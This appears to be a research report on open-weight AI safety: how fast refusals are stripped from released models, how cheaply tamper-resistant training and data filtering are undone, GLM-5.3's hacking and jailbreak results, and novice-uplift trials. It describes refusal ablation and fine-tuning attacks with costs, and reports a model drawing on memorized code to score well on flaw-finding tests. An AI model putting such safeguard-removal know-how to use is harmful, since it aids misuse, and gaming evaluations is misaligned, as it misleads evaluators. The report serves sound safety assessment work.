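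The shortest figure is the 90 minutes that Weidmann reported for Google's Gemma 4, which covers only the removal of the refusals.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, saying that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed further hardening. By early October, Hugging Face had taken down a modified copy that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker. The copy may have been online for most of September, since the takedown establishes only that it existed by early October.

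| Model | Weights released | Evidence of modification | Model delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 20 January 2025 | Catalogue date of a modified copy, 22 January 2025 | About 2 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Press report, mid-August 2025 | At most about 10 days |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Tool developer's account | 90 minutes for the removal alone |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Takedown of a modified copy, early October 2026 | At most about 6 weeks |

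Two of these figures are upper limits, so the table doesn't show that delays are getting longer. The sample is also biased, because all four models were famous and journalists rarely write about a model that nobody has modified. The figures are good evidence that a popular model can lose its refusals within days. They are very weak evidence about the average release, and they don't measure whether a modified copy worked as well as the original.

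### Will coding agents shorten the method delay?

AI coding agents can write and test software with little supervision, which is most of the work of turning a published technique into an easy tool. No study appears to have timed an agent on this task, and 10a Labs' survey doesn't cover it, so there is no direct evidence of how much agents speed it up.

Programming was a small part of the delay for refusal ablation, so a coding agent that did all of it in a day would probably have saved only a few weeks. But faster programming also makes weak demand matter less, because a skilled volunteer needs much less reason to spend an afternoon building a tool than a month of evenings. Heretic is already simple to use, so the time still to be saved is in adding new methods to programs like it.

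Agents could also make the tool unnecessary. If a person can give an agent a research paper and get back a working script, the method delay for that person ends the day the paper comes out, even if nobody ever packages the technique. An agent from a company that screens requests might decline the job, and the person still has to know the paper exists, have suitable hardware and be able to tell whether the result works. Someone who can do all that is closer to a hobbyist than a novice, but hobbyists publish what they make, so novices would benefit soon afterwards.

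### A forecast

A reasonable estimate is that the delay for the next method has about an 80 percent chance of falling between a few days and 12 months, and a roughly even chance of being under three months. The low end applies to a method that fits into an existing program, as the newest one did, and the high end to a method that needs a new program or that few people see a use for. Refusal ablation's 17 months is a plausible worst case for would-be misusers, since it included the time someone took to build the first general tool.

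The best estimate of model delay is a few hours to two weeks for a popular model that runs on a single machine, and up to two months for the largest models or those with unusual designs.

Confidence in the first estimate is fairly low because it rests on one completed case of refusal removal, one further method that was released as part of a tool, and some partial analogies. The estimate for popular models is firmer because the dated cases and the first-mover calculation agree, though neither is strong evidence alone.

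If a popular release stayed unmodified for three months despite obvious interest and available hardware, that would be a good reason to lengthen both estimates. A decision by GitHub or the main model-sharing sites to consistently remove modification tools and modified models would be another, because the present speed depends on people being able to work together in public. A documented case of an agent turning a new paper into a working tool within days would justify reducing the upper estimate of the method delay from a year to a month or two.

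## Can developers make open models harder to modify, and for how long?

Developers can make some specialist knowledge harder to restore to a released model, but nobody has found a reliable way to stop people from removing its refusals. The best method so far is to leave hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns what it contains. Even then, less than $100 of computing has undone much or all of the effect in published tests. Finding the right text to train on may well be a bigger obstacle than computing, and it might delay people for months where such text is scarce.

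### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

Safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so removing the refusals makes that knowledge available again. This takes little effort because further training rarely changes what a model can do, according to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities, and a little more training can bring them back.

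Researchers have also tried to delete knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from these attempts that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

Data filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before training starts. Tools like Heretic can remove a filtered model's refusals, but they can't supply the missing information. To add it, someone has to collect suitable text and train the model on it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that versions of the model with their refusals removed gave no useful answers in the paper's tests of military knowledge, although a model that was simply weak would have produced the same result.

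### Training meant to resist tampering

From about 2024, researchers tried to make refusals and unlearning survive changes to a model's weights. One well-known method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model to withstand it. Other methods scramble the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. Researchers usually measure it in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the weights.

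Early claims for these defences were too optimistic. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have broken the best defences within several hundred. One likely reason is that a defence's developers test it against a limited set of attacks, while an attacker can keep trying until something works.

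Hossain and colleagues ran a much wider durability evaluation, the Waterloo and FAR.AI test in which all 21 open-weight models lost their safeguards. Five of the 21 were versions that other researchers had specially hardened. The testers tried 40 configurations of each kind of tampering on each model. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but be useless. Even so, every model ended up above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully it complied with harmful requests.

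*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defences meant to keep hazardous biology out of a model. All ten defences failed under at least some training conditions, and most failed within tens of training steps. TAR, one of the ten, lasted about 65 to 125 steps in four of the five conditions and held until the end of the test in the fifth.

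Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on the broad class of defences that slow down further training. Someone who understands such a defence can restore the normal speed, and the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size. These defences could still stop well-meaning users from weakening refusals by accident. Against deliberate misuse, they expect even a demanding obstacle to deter only people with little skill and few resources.

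### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for specialist terms and approved the roughly 91 percent that contained few or none. A small AI model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then assessed the rest. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged.

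The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats. The models' scores rose, but *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, reports that the models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

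The team found no loss of ability in other subjects. But its models were less capable than others of the same size, so the team could have missed a loss that appears only in stronger models.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well if the abstract was in the prompt. They argue that a model adds little danger then, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. This is convincing when one passage answers the question, but less so when an AI agent can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds for someone who wouldn't understand them. Adding an older defence made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood everything they tried.

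In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI didn't expect filtering to withstand training on unlimited amounts of good data, but hoped it would be enough against people who had little. Later results support EleutherAI's more modest claim.

### Results from 2026

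Rosati and colleagues included O'Brien's filtered model in their tests. Under one set of conditions, it scored above 60 percent on a multiple-choice biology test after about 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it had reportedly withstood. The other defences lasted between 20 and 66 steps under the same conditions, so filtering was still the most durable, but by a factor of two to six instead of more than ten. The test may explain part of the discrepancy, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer by guesswork, after finding that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent.

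Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing the document filter, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much.

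*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with periodic training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. That was still only about 2 million tokens, which is a few hundred research papers, or roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. Both studies measured how well a model predicts medical text, which it may relearn sooner than the facts it needs to pass an exam. This could explain why these amounts are so far below O'Brien's 305 million tokens.

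Protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, also lost their protection cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good with others. The researchers then restored the lost performance. At their prices, the computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion.

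If that cost kept rising in proportion to model size, restoring a model 100 times larger would take $5,000 to $8,000, enough to discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. It is unclear whether language models follow the same pattern. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone stayed about the same as the models grew, so only the cost of processing each token would rise.

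### Tamper resistance as a budget

A number of training steps says little about who could carry them out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. It is more useful to express tamper resistance as the budget a person needs to undo the safeguard:

total cost = computing + data + skilled time,

for the cheapest approach that works. A defence that makes one approach very expensive achieves little if another is still cheap.

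| Safeguard | Computing | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Under $0.20 in an early demonstration | Almost none | Running a command, now that tools exist |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually tens to hundreds of steps | A modest set of examples | Experience of training models |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Under $100 | Specialist papers, expensive to assemble from scratch | Experience of training models |
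| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 | Public protein sequences | Experience of training models |

The first figure comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which cites an experiment on a closed model that OpenAI let customers train further. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness if customers can train them.

Maiwald and colleagues estimated the $100 from the machine time that O'Brien's team reported, and it applies only if the right data is already at hand. It may be too low for a full recovery, since the filtered models hadn't quite caught up with the unfiltered one, or too high if Rosati and colleagues' quicker result is typical.

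For hazardous biology, data is probably the largest expense. O'Brien and colleagues used papers from a project that spent more than $200,000 making its datasets and tests. That material was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous data, which would probably be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. For protein models, by contrast, most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that hazardous data may need access controls as well as filtering.

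### When the expert shares the result

The budget applies only to the first person who undoes a safeguard. Suppose this takes an expert one 40-hour week at $100 an hour, plus $100 of computing, for a total of $4,100. If the expert then publishes the restored model and 10,000 people download it, the work costs 41 cents per user, and the users pay none of it. A defence ten times as strong would take the expert ten weeks and cost $41,000, but the users would still pay nothing.

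A stronger defence can still protect the public for a while, because fewer people can afford to be the first to break it, and those who can need longer to do so. But people can share the data used to modify a model, as well as the modified model itself. The $200,000 collection is available to researchers who register, so O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to create their own.

No study appears to have timed how long outsiders take to undo one of these defences after a real release, so any estimate is rough. Training meant to protect refusals probably adds no more than a few days for a popular model of modest size. O'Brien's team needed about four hours for 10,000 training steps on two specialised processors, so several hundred steps would take minutes. Most of the delay would be the time an expert spends finding an approach that works. Filtering the training data might add a week or two if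 suitable data is public, and several months if someone has to assemble it with expert help. It adds no delay if people can download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

### Which dangers filtering suits

Specialist biological knowledge is a good candidate for filtering from training data because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well against tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested another team's models, which were trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones.

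Hacking is a poor candidate because it relies heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to be good at. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tests a different way of controlling hazardous knowledge, notes that harmless security knowledge is closely related to the hazardous kind, so a model can easily end up refusing legitimate questions.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. The researchers filtered out papers on cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics, and the models became worse at predicting text on those subjects. The effect grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. But the models still learned from large amounts of ordinary code, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could hack. A model that can read code, spot mistakes and run programs could probably work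 out much of what the missing papers would have taught it. Filtering is even less suited to preventing scams, since writing a persuasive message requires hardly any specialist knowledge.

Even in biology, filtering can remove knowledge that people need for good purposes, such as making vaccines. When Anthropic tested filtering, it found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose, but it left open how well a filter can separate harmful uses of science from legitimate ones. Roland and colleagues propose training the sensitive subjects into separate modules, which a developer could delete before releasing the weights and keep in a closed version for trusted users. This also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With half the training data unlabeled, the filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 percent of its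 training. For the modular model, the figure was 60 percent. But Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap too much.

Discarding text may also make a model worse overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, not filtering can work best. The paper studies filters for low-quality text, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering hazardous material. Still, a developer running short of text has a reason to resist a filter as broad as O'Brien's strictest, which removed more than 8 percent of documents.

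Governments could use the same methods for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that filtering lets whoever controls the training data remove facts, historical events or whole viewpoints. Filtering is attractive for both safety and censorship because users can't easily restore what is missing. If a government censored a model this way, the low cost of undoing it would help the public, because anyone with the missing text and some experience training models could restore the knowledge and share the result.

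## How much can an unskilled person do once a model no longer refuses?

A person with a model that answers everything still needs the skill, equipment and money to do harm with the answers. In hacking, open-weight models now do part of the skilled work, but no published experiment appears to have measured how far a novice gets with one. The experimental evidence is better in biology, where the largest laboratory trial found that novices with AI help were no more likely than those without it to finish the core tasks, although the models they used are now more than a year old.

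### GLM-5.3's hacking scores

Several organisations have tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, the model whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with the company's own closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

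*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce that gap. On 100 other tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, Mythos Preview scored 6 percent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

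An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

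GLM-5.3's refusals gave little protection. Anthropic tried three ways of getting past them in simulated tests, and the model complied with the harmful task between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Refusal ablation produced the 100 percent rate and cost about $4,400 in computing. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions. This result suggests that refusals can be removed from a model this large without damaging it, which Hadley had doubted in July.

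Anthropic competes with Z.ai, doesn't release its own weights and ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. As Vonk points out, Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" leaves out the two weeks that Z.ai said it spent on safety work. These are reasons to look for tests by other organisations, and two have published some.

### Why the assessments differ

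The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, but clearly weaker than the best US models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results that Irregular, an AI security company, published in October.

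| Evaluator and test | What counted as success | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | A complete exploit, per attempt | 50 of 410 (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
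| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | A simulated multistage attack completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

Anthropic and CAISI got 12 and 61 percent on the same exploit-building test, mainly because they scored it differently. If a model succeeds in 12 percent of single attempts, it will succeed at least once in three attempts on at most 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent, of tasks. The rest of CAISI's figure must come from partial credit or from differences in how the two teams ran the test. In its assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI counted the tasks on which the model reached each milestone towards an exploit, so a model can score well without often completing one.

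The two organisations also compared GLM-5.3 with different US models. One used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring, while CAISI used the best US results available in September. GLM-5.3 could therefore match Mythos Preview and still be about four months behind the leading models, as CAISI estimates, or six to seven months behind, as Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both organisations tested the US models with their safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

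Irregular tested something closer to a whole attack. In each of the three scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed, it started from a foothold in one application, reached other machines on a simulated network and extracted the target data, repairing its own scripts when they failed. Irregular used the model as Z.ai had released it, and it refused none of the tasks, whereas Anthropic measured a refusal rate of over 90 percent. The most likely explanation seems to be that GLM-5.3 refuses plainly criminal requests but accepts technical tasks that could be legitimate security work. Removing the refusals would not have helped an attacker with tasks of that kind.

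Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, then reviewed the transcripts with help from an AI agent. In about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, the model used code it had memorized in training. In some runs the memorized code gave it an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. A model that can compare a program with a clean copy it has memorized will look better at finding flaws than it would on unfamiliar software. Memorized code could also have raised GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Memorization matters less for the multistage attacks, which involve much more than spotting a flaw.

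### What the scores say about novices

Specialists ran all of these tests. They chose the targets, built an environment for the model to work in and knew what success would look like. The person involved spent less than an hour but does this work for a living, and a novice couldn't make up for that lack of experience by spending a week on it.

However, the model worked alone in the automated tests, so anyone able to start the same run should get the same result. If somebody packages the set-up in a tool, as happened with Heretic for refusal removal, anyone can use the specialist's work.

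Repetition can also replace some skill. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 72 percent chance of producing at least one working exploit. Real attempts aren't independent, since there are some flaws the model will fail to exploit however often it tries. But a computer can easily check whether an exploit works, so a novice can keep trying without understanding why earlier attempts failed. The novice can do this safely only on their own machine, because a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner.

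An attacker with a working exploit still has much to do before a crime succeeds. Organisations patch Google products quickly, so exploits for known Chrome flaws soon have few targets left. The attacker also has to bring victims to the page that hosts the exploit, avoid detection and find a way to make money. LockBit gave its affiliates working ransomware, but up to 59 percent of them earned nothing.

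Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If he is right, scores for building exploits are weak evidence of what novices can or can't do, and multistage tests are better evidence. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* cites the help that models give low-skill operators as a main reason for multistage testing. Going by Irregular's results, a novice who left everything to GLM-5.3 would have failed in at least ten of the 13 scenarios. A year earlier, the novice would probably have failed in all of them, since Irregular first saw this kind of performance in a closed model released in December 2025.

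The obvious experiment would give the same target to three groups: novices with a model, specialists with the same model, and novices without AI. Nobody appears to have published one for hacking. The closest studies come from education. Several use capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text.

- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) asked how close AI help could bring a learner with no experience of penetration testing to the results of people who had attempted a national challenge. It reports signs of faster progress. But the comparison is with other contestants, so it can't show how the same learner would have done without AI.
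- *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) used data from a real contest to study how results depend on the share of the work that people leave to the AI. That is useful for judging whether human skill still matters, but it isn't a test of novices with and without AI.
- *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Detecting intrusions is a defender's job, and the person has to classify data, not carry out a long plan.

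All three suggest that AI helps beginners in security, but none measures whether it lets a beginner commit a crime they couldn't have committed without it. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. It found that low-skilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools, but it predates both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who used AI on computer-based biology tasks with novices who could use the internet but no AI. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it. Their finding that AI made novices about four times as accurate is a ratio of odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

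One test in the study showed no benefit from AI. On long-form virology questions, novices without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the AI didn't help because they had given everyone the main research paper on the subject, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. If so, much of the AI's benefit on the other tests may have come from finding information.

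Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

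The companies' separate safety filters were off, so the trial is a reasonable guide to how much a cooperative model can help a novice. Its closed models were among the best of their time, so participants had at least as much help as an open-weight model could then have given them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This result is very imprecise because so few people in either group finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

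Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 percent. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing and maintaining living cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four tasks after basic pipetting. A pooled analysis that the researchers added after seeing the results estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's,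 with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within two months, but weak evidence that they made no difference at all. Hong and colleagues say their results may be unsuitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do, and models have improved a great deal since. The earlier hands-on studies they cite are little help because they had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

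### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can't fully put into words. In a biology laboratory, it includes handling cells without contaminating them, judging by eye whether they are healthy, and measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. People usually learn these skills by watching someone and then practising.

The trial offers some direct evidence for this. The first task was to dilute a dye accurately, and so few participants managed it at first that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day to let people move on. Participants with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the hand movements. Participants with AI also came to find it less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while those without it grew more convinced that it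 would have helped them.

A lack of hands-on skill explains only part of the failure rate. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell work, which experts had expected to be hard for novices because it depends so much on tacit knowledge. People who used the models more did no better at it than people who used them less. Assembling DNA went much worse than the researchers had expected, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell.

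Better models could remove the errors in their advice without improving the user's manual skills. Hong and colleagues mention a newer AI system for biology that makes far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences. Bad advice is therefore probably a smaller barrier than it was in 2025, though no trial of the same size has yet measured how much smaller.

Participants in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, hourly pay and an inventory to order materials from. Someone acting alone would have to find the money and premises, buy supplies without attracting attention and combine the separate steps into a single project. But a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and ask other people for help, which participants were not allowed to do.

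Mistakes also take longer to show up in biology than in hacking. An attempt at an exploit may fail within hours and cost a few dollars, and the software reports the failure. A cell culture can take days to fail, uses up materials and may not show what went wrong. Trial and error is therefore a much poorer substitute for skill in biology, and a text-only AI model cannot carry out the experiments itself. Equipment that automates laboratory work could change that, but Hong and colleagues did not test it.

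### Crimes on record

Few documented crimes clearly involved an open-weight model, and fewer depended on removing its refusals. The clearest examples of the second kind are the role-play services that Lin and colleagues found simulating the abuse of children, which developers specifically train models to refuse. Customers needed no skill because the service they were buying was the text the model wrote.

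Removing refusals probably matters less for fraud. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, where previously they might have bought a chatbot built for crime. Such messages often resemble ordinary business writing, which any model will produce. An unmodified model would therefore often have worked, though a modified one saves the criminal some trouble.

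The same applies to much hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models in the comparison. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking without altering its weights. These discussions show interest in using the model, but not that the hacking succeeded. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described them, also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals' skill in using AI lagged behind their ambitions.

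Axios also reported in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. These agents are programs that can direct a closed model as easily as an open one. The report therefore doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model, let alone a modified one, and novices don't typically attack governments.

The best-known cases of AI agents carrying out real intrusions involve a closed model. Saxe cites two reports by Anthropic, one on a criminal who used its model Claude for what the company called "vibe hacking" and one on a spying campaign. In both, the attackers got substantial help from a model that still had its safeguards. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had records of the attacks, so published cases will understate the role of open-weight models in crime.

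This makes the lack of known GLM-5.3 attacks hard to interpret. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it by 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai released the weights. He sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. If GLM-5.3 had contributed to one serious attack a week and investigators had publicly traced one in 20 of them to the model (both numbers are invented), the chance of hearing about none in 39 days would still be about 75 percent. With ten such attacks a week and the same tracing rate, the chance would fall to about 6 percent, so the lack of reports is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks.

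## How should an uplift assessment count the expertise barrier?

An uplift assessment estimates how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their other means of doing it. For an open-weight model, the assessor should normally assume that the refusals are gone, because one expert can remove them for everyone. With a popular model, someone probably will within two weeks. The expertise barrier therefore counts only as a short delay. For the most serious harms, the assessor should also assume that a capable group has trained the model further for the harmful task. OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, but few other developers have reported doing either.

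### Three assumptions about the attacker

The simplest approach is to send the released model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This assumes that the expertise barrier stops everyone from using a modified copy. Once the first modified copy appears, the result is no longer a valid estimate of deliberate misuse, though it still helps predict accidental harm to people who use the official version.

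An assessor can remove the model's refusals before measuring what it can do. This assumes that getting a cooperative model takes no expertise. New removal tools cannot change the result, because there are no refusals left to remove, but the same weights may become more capable when someone connects them to better software or trains them further.

The most demanding approach is to assume that a skilled adversary has also trained the model for harm. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier open-weight models assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment has to cover malicious further training. The resulting estimate should stay valid longest, though it depends on how well the testers train the model, and training methods improve. It can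 also overstate the danger to the public, since a group with that much money and skill may keep its version private.

| Assumption | Who the barrier holds back | What ends the result's validity |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | Everyone | The first modified copy, often within days |
| Refusals gone | Nobody who wants a cooperative model | Better agent software or further training |
| Trained for harm | Nobody, if the adversary shares the model | Better training methods, data or agent software |

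The gap between the first two rows probably grows as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability with and without safeguards is greater for larger models, so testing the released version becomes more misleading as models get bigger.

None of these approaches measures the skill of the person using the model, which takes a trial with human participants.

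### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure, access to specialist data and millions of dollars for computing. This adversary could do a lot of additional training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

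The study tested whether gpt-oss could reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study therefore assumed that an expert would modify the model and estimated the danger from novices using it, which is a sensible combination for an open-weight model.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold.

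In biology, the choice of assumption made a large difference on one test. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the version trained for harm beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. That version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

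In hacking, the assumption hardly mattered. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and further training improved performance slightly at most. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of professional-level contest problems. That many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

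OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, without significantly advancing it. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. A test that made only those two changes would probably have revealed most of the danger with a fraction of the effort. This may not hold for other models, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, which left less for an adversary to add.

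Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has a known bias toward overstating how much gpt-oss added. They did not train the other models for harm or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an adversary could get out of those models. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss's own abilities, and therefore how much it added, because the training data were limited and the software around the model was basic.

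OpenAI was also judging its own product. It asked the organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers worked from a draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. Their review is a useful check on the design but much weaker than an independent repeat of the tests.

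### What other developers reported

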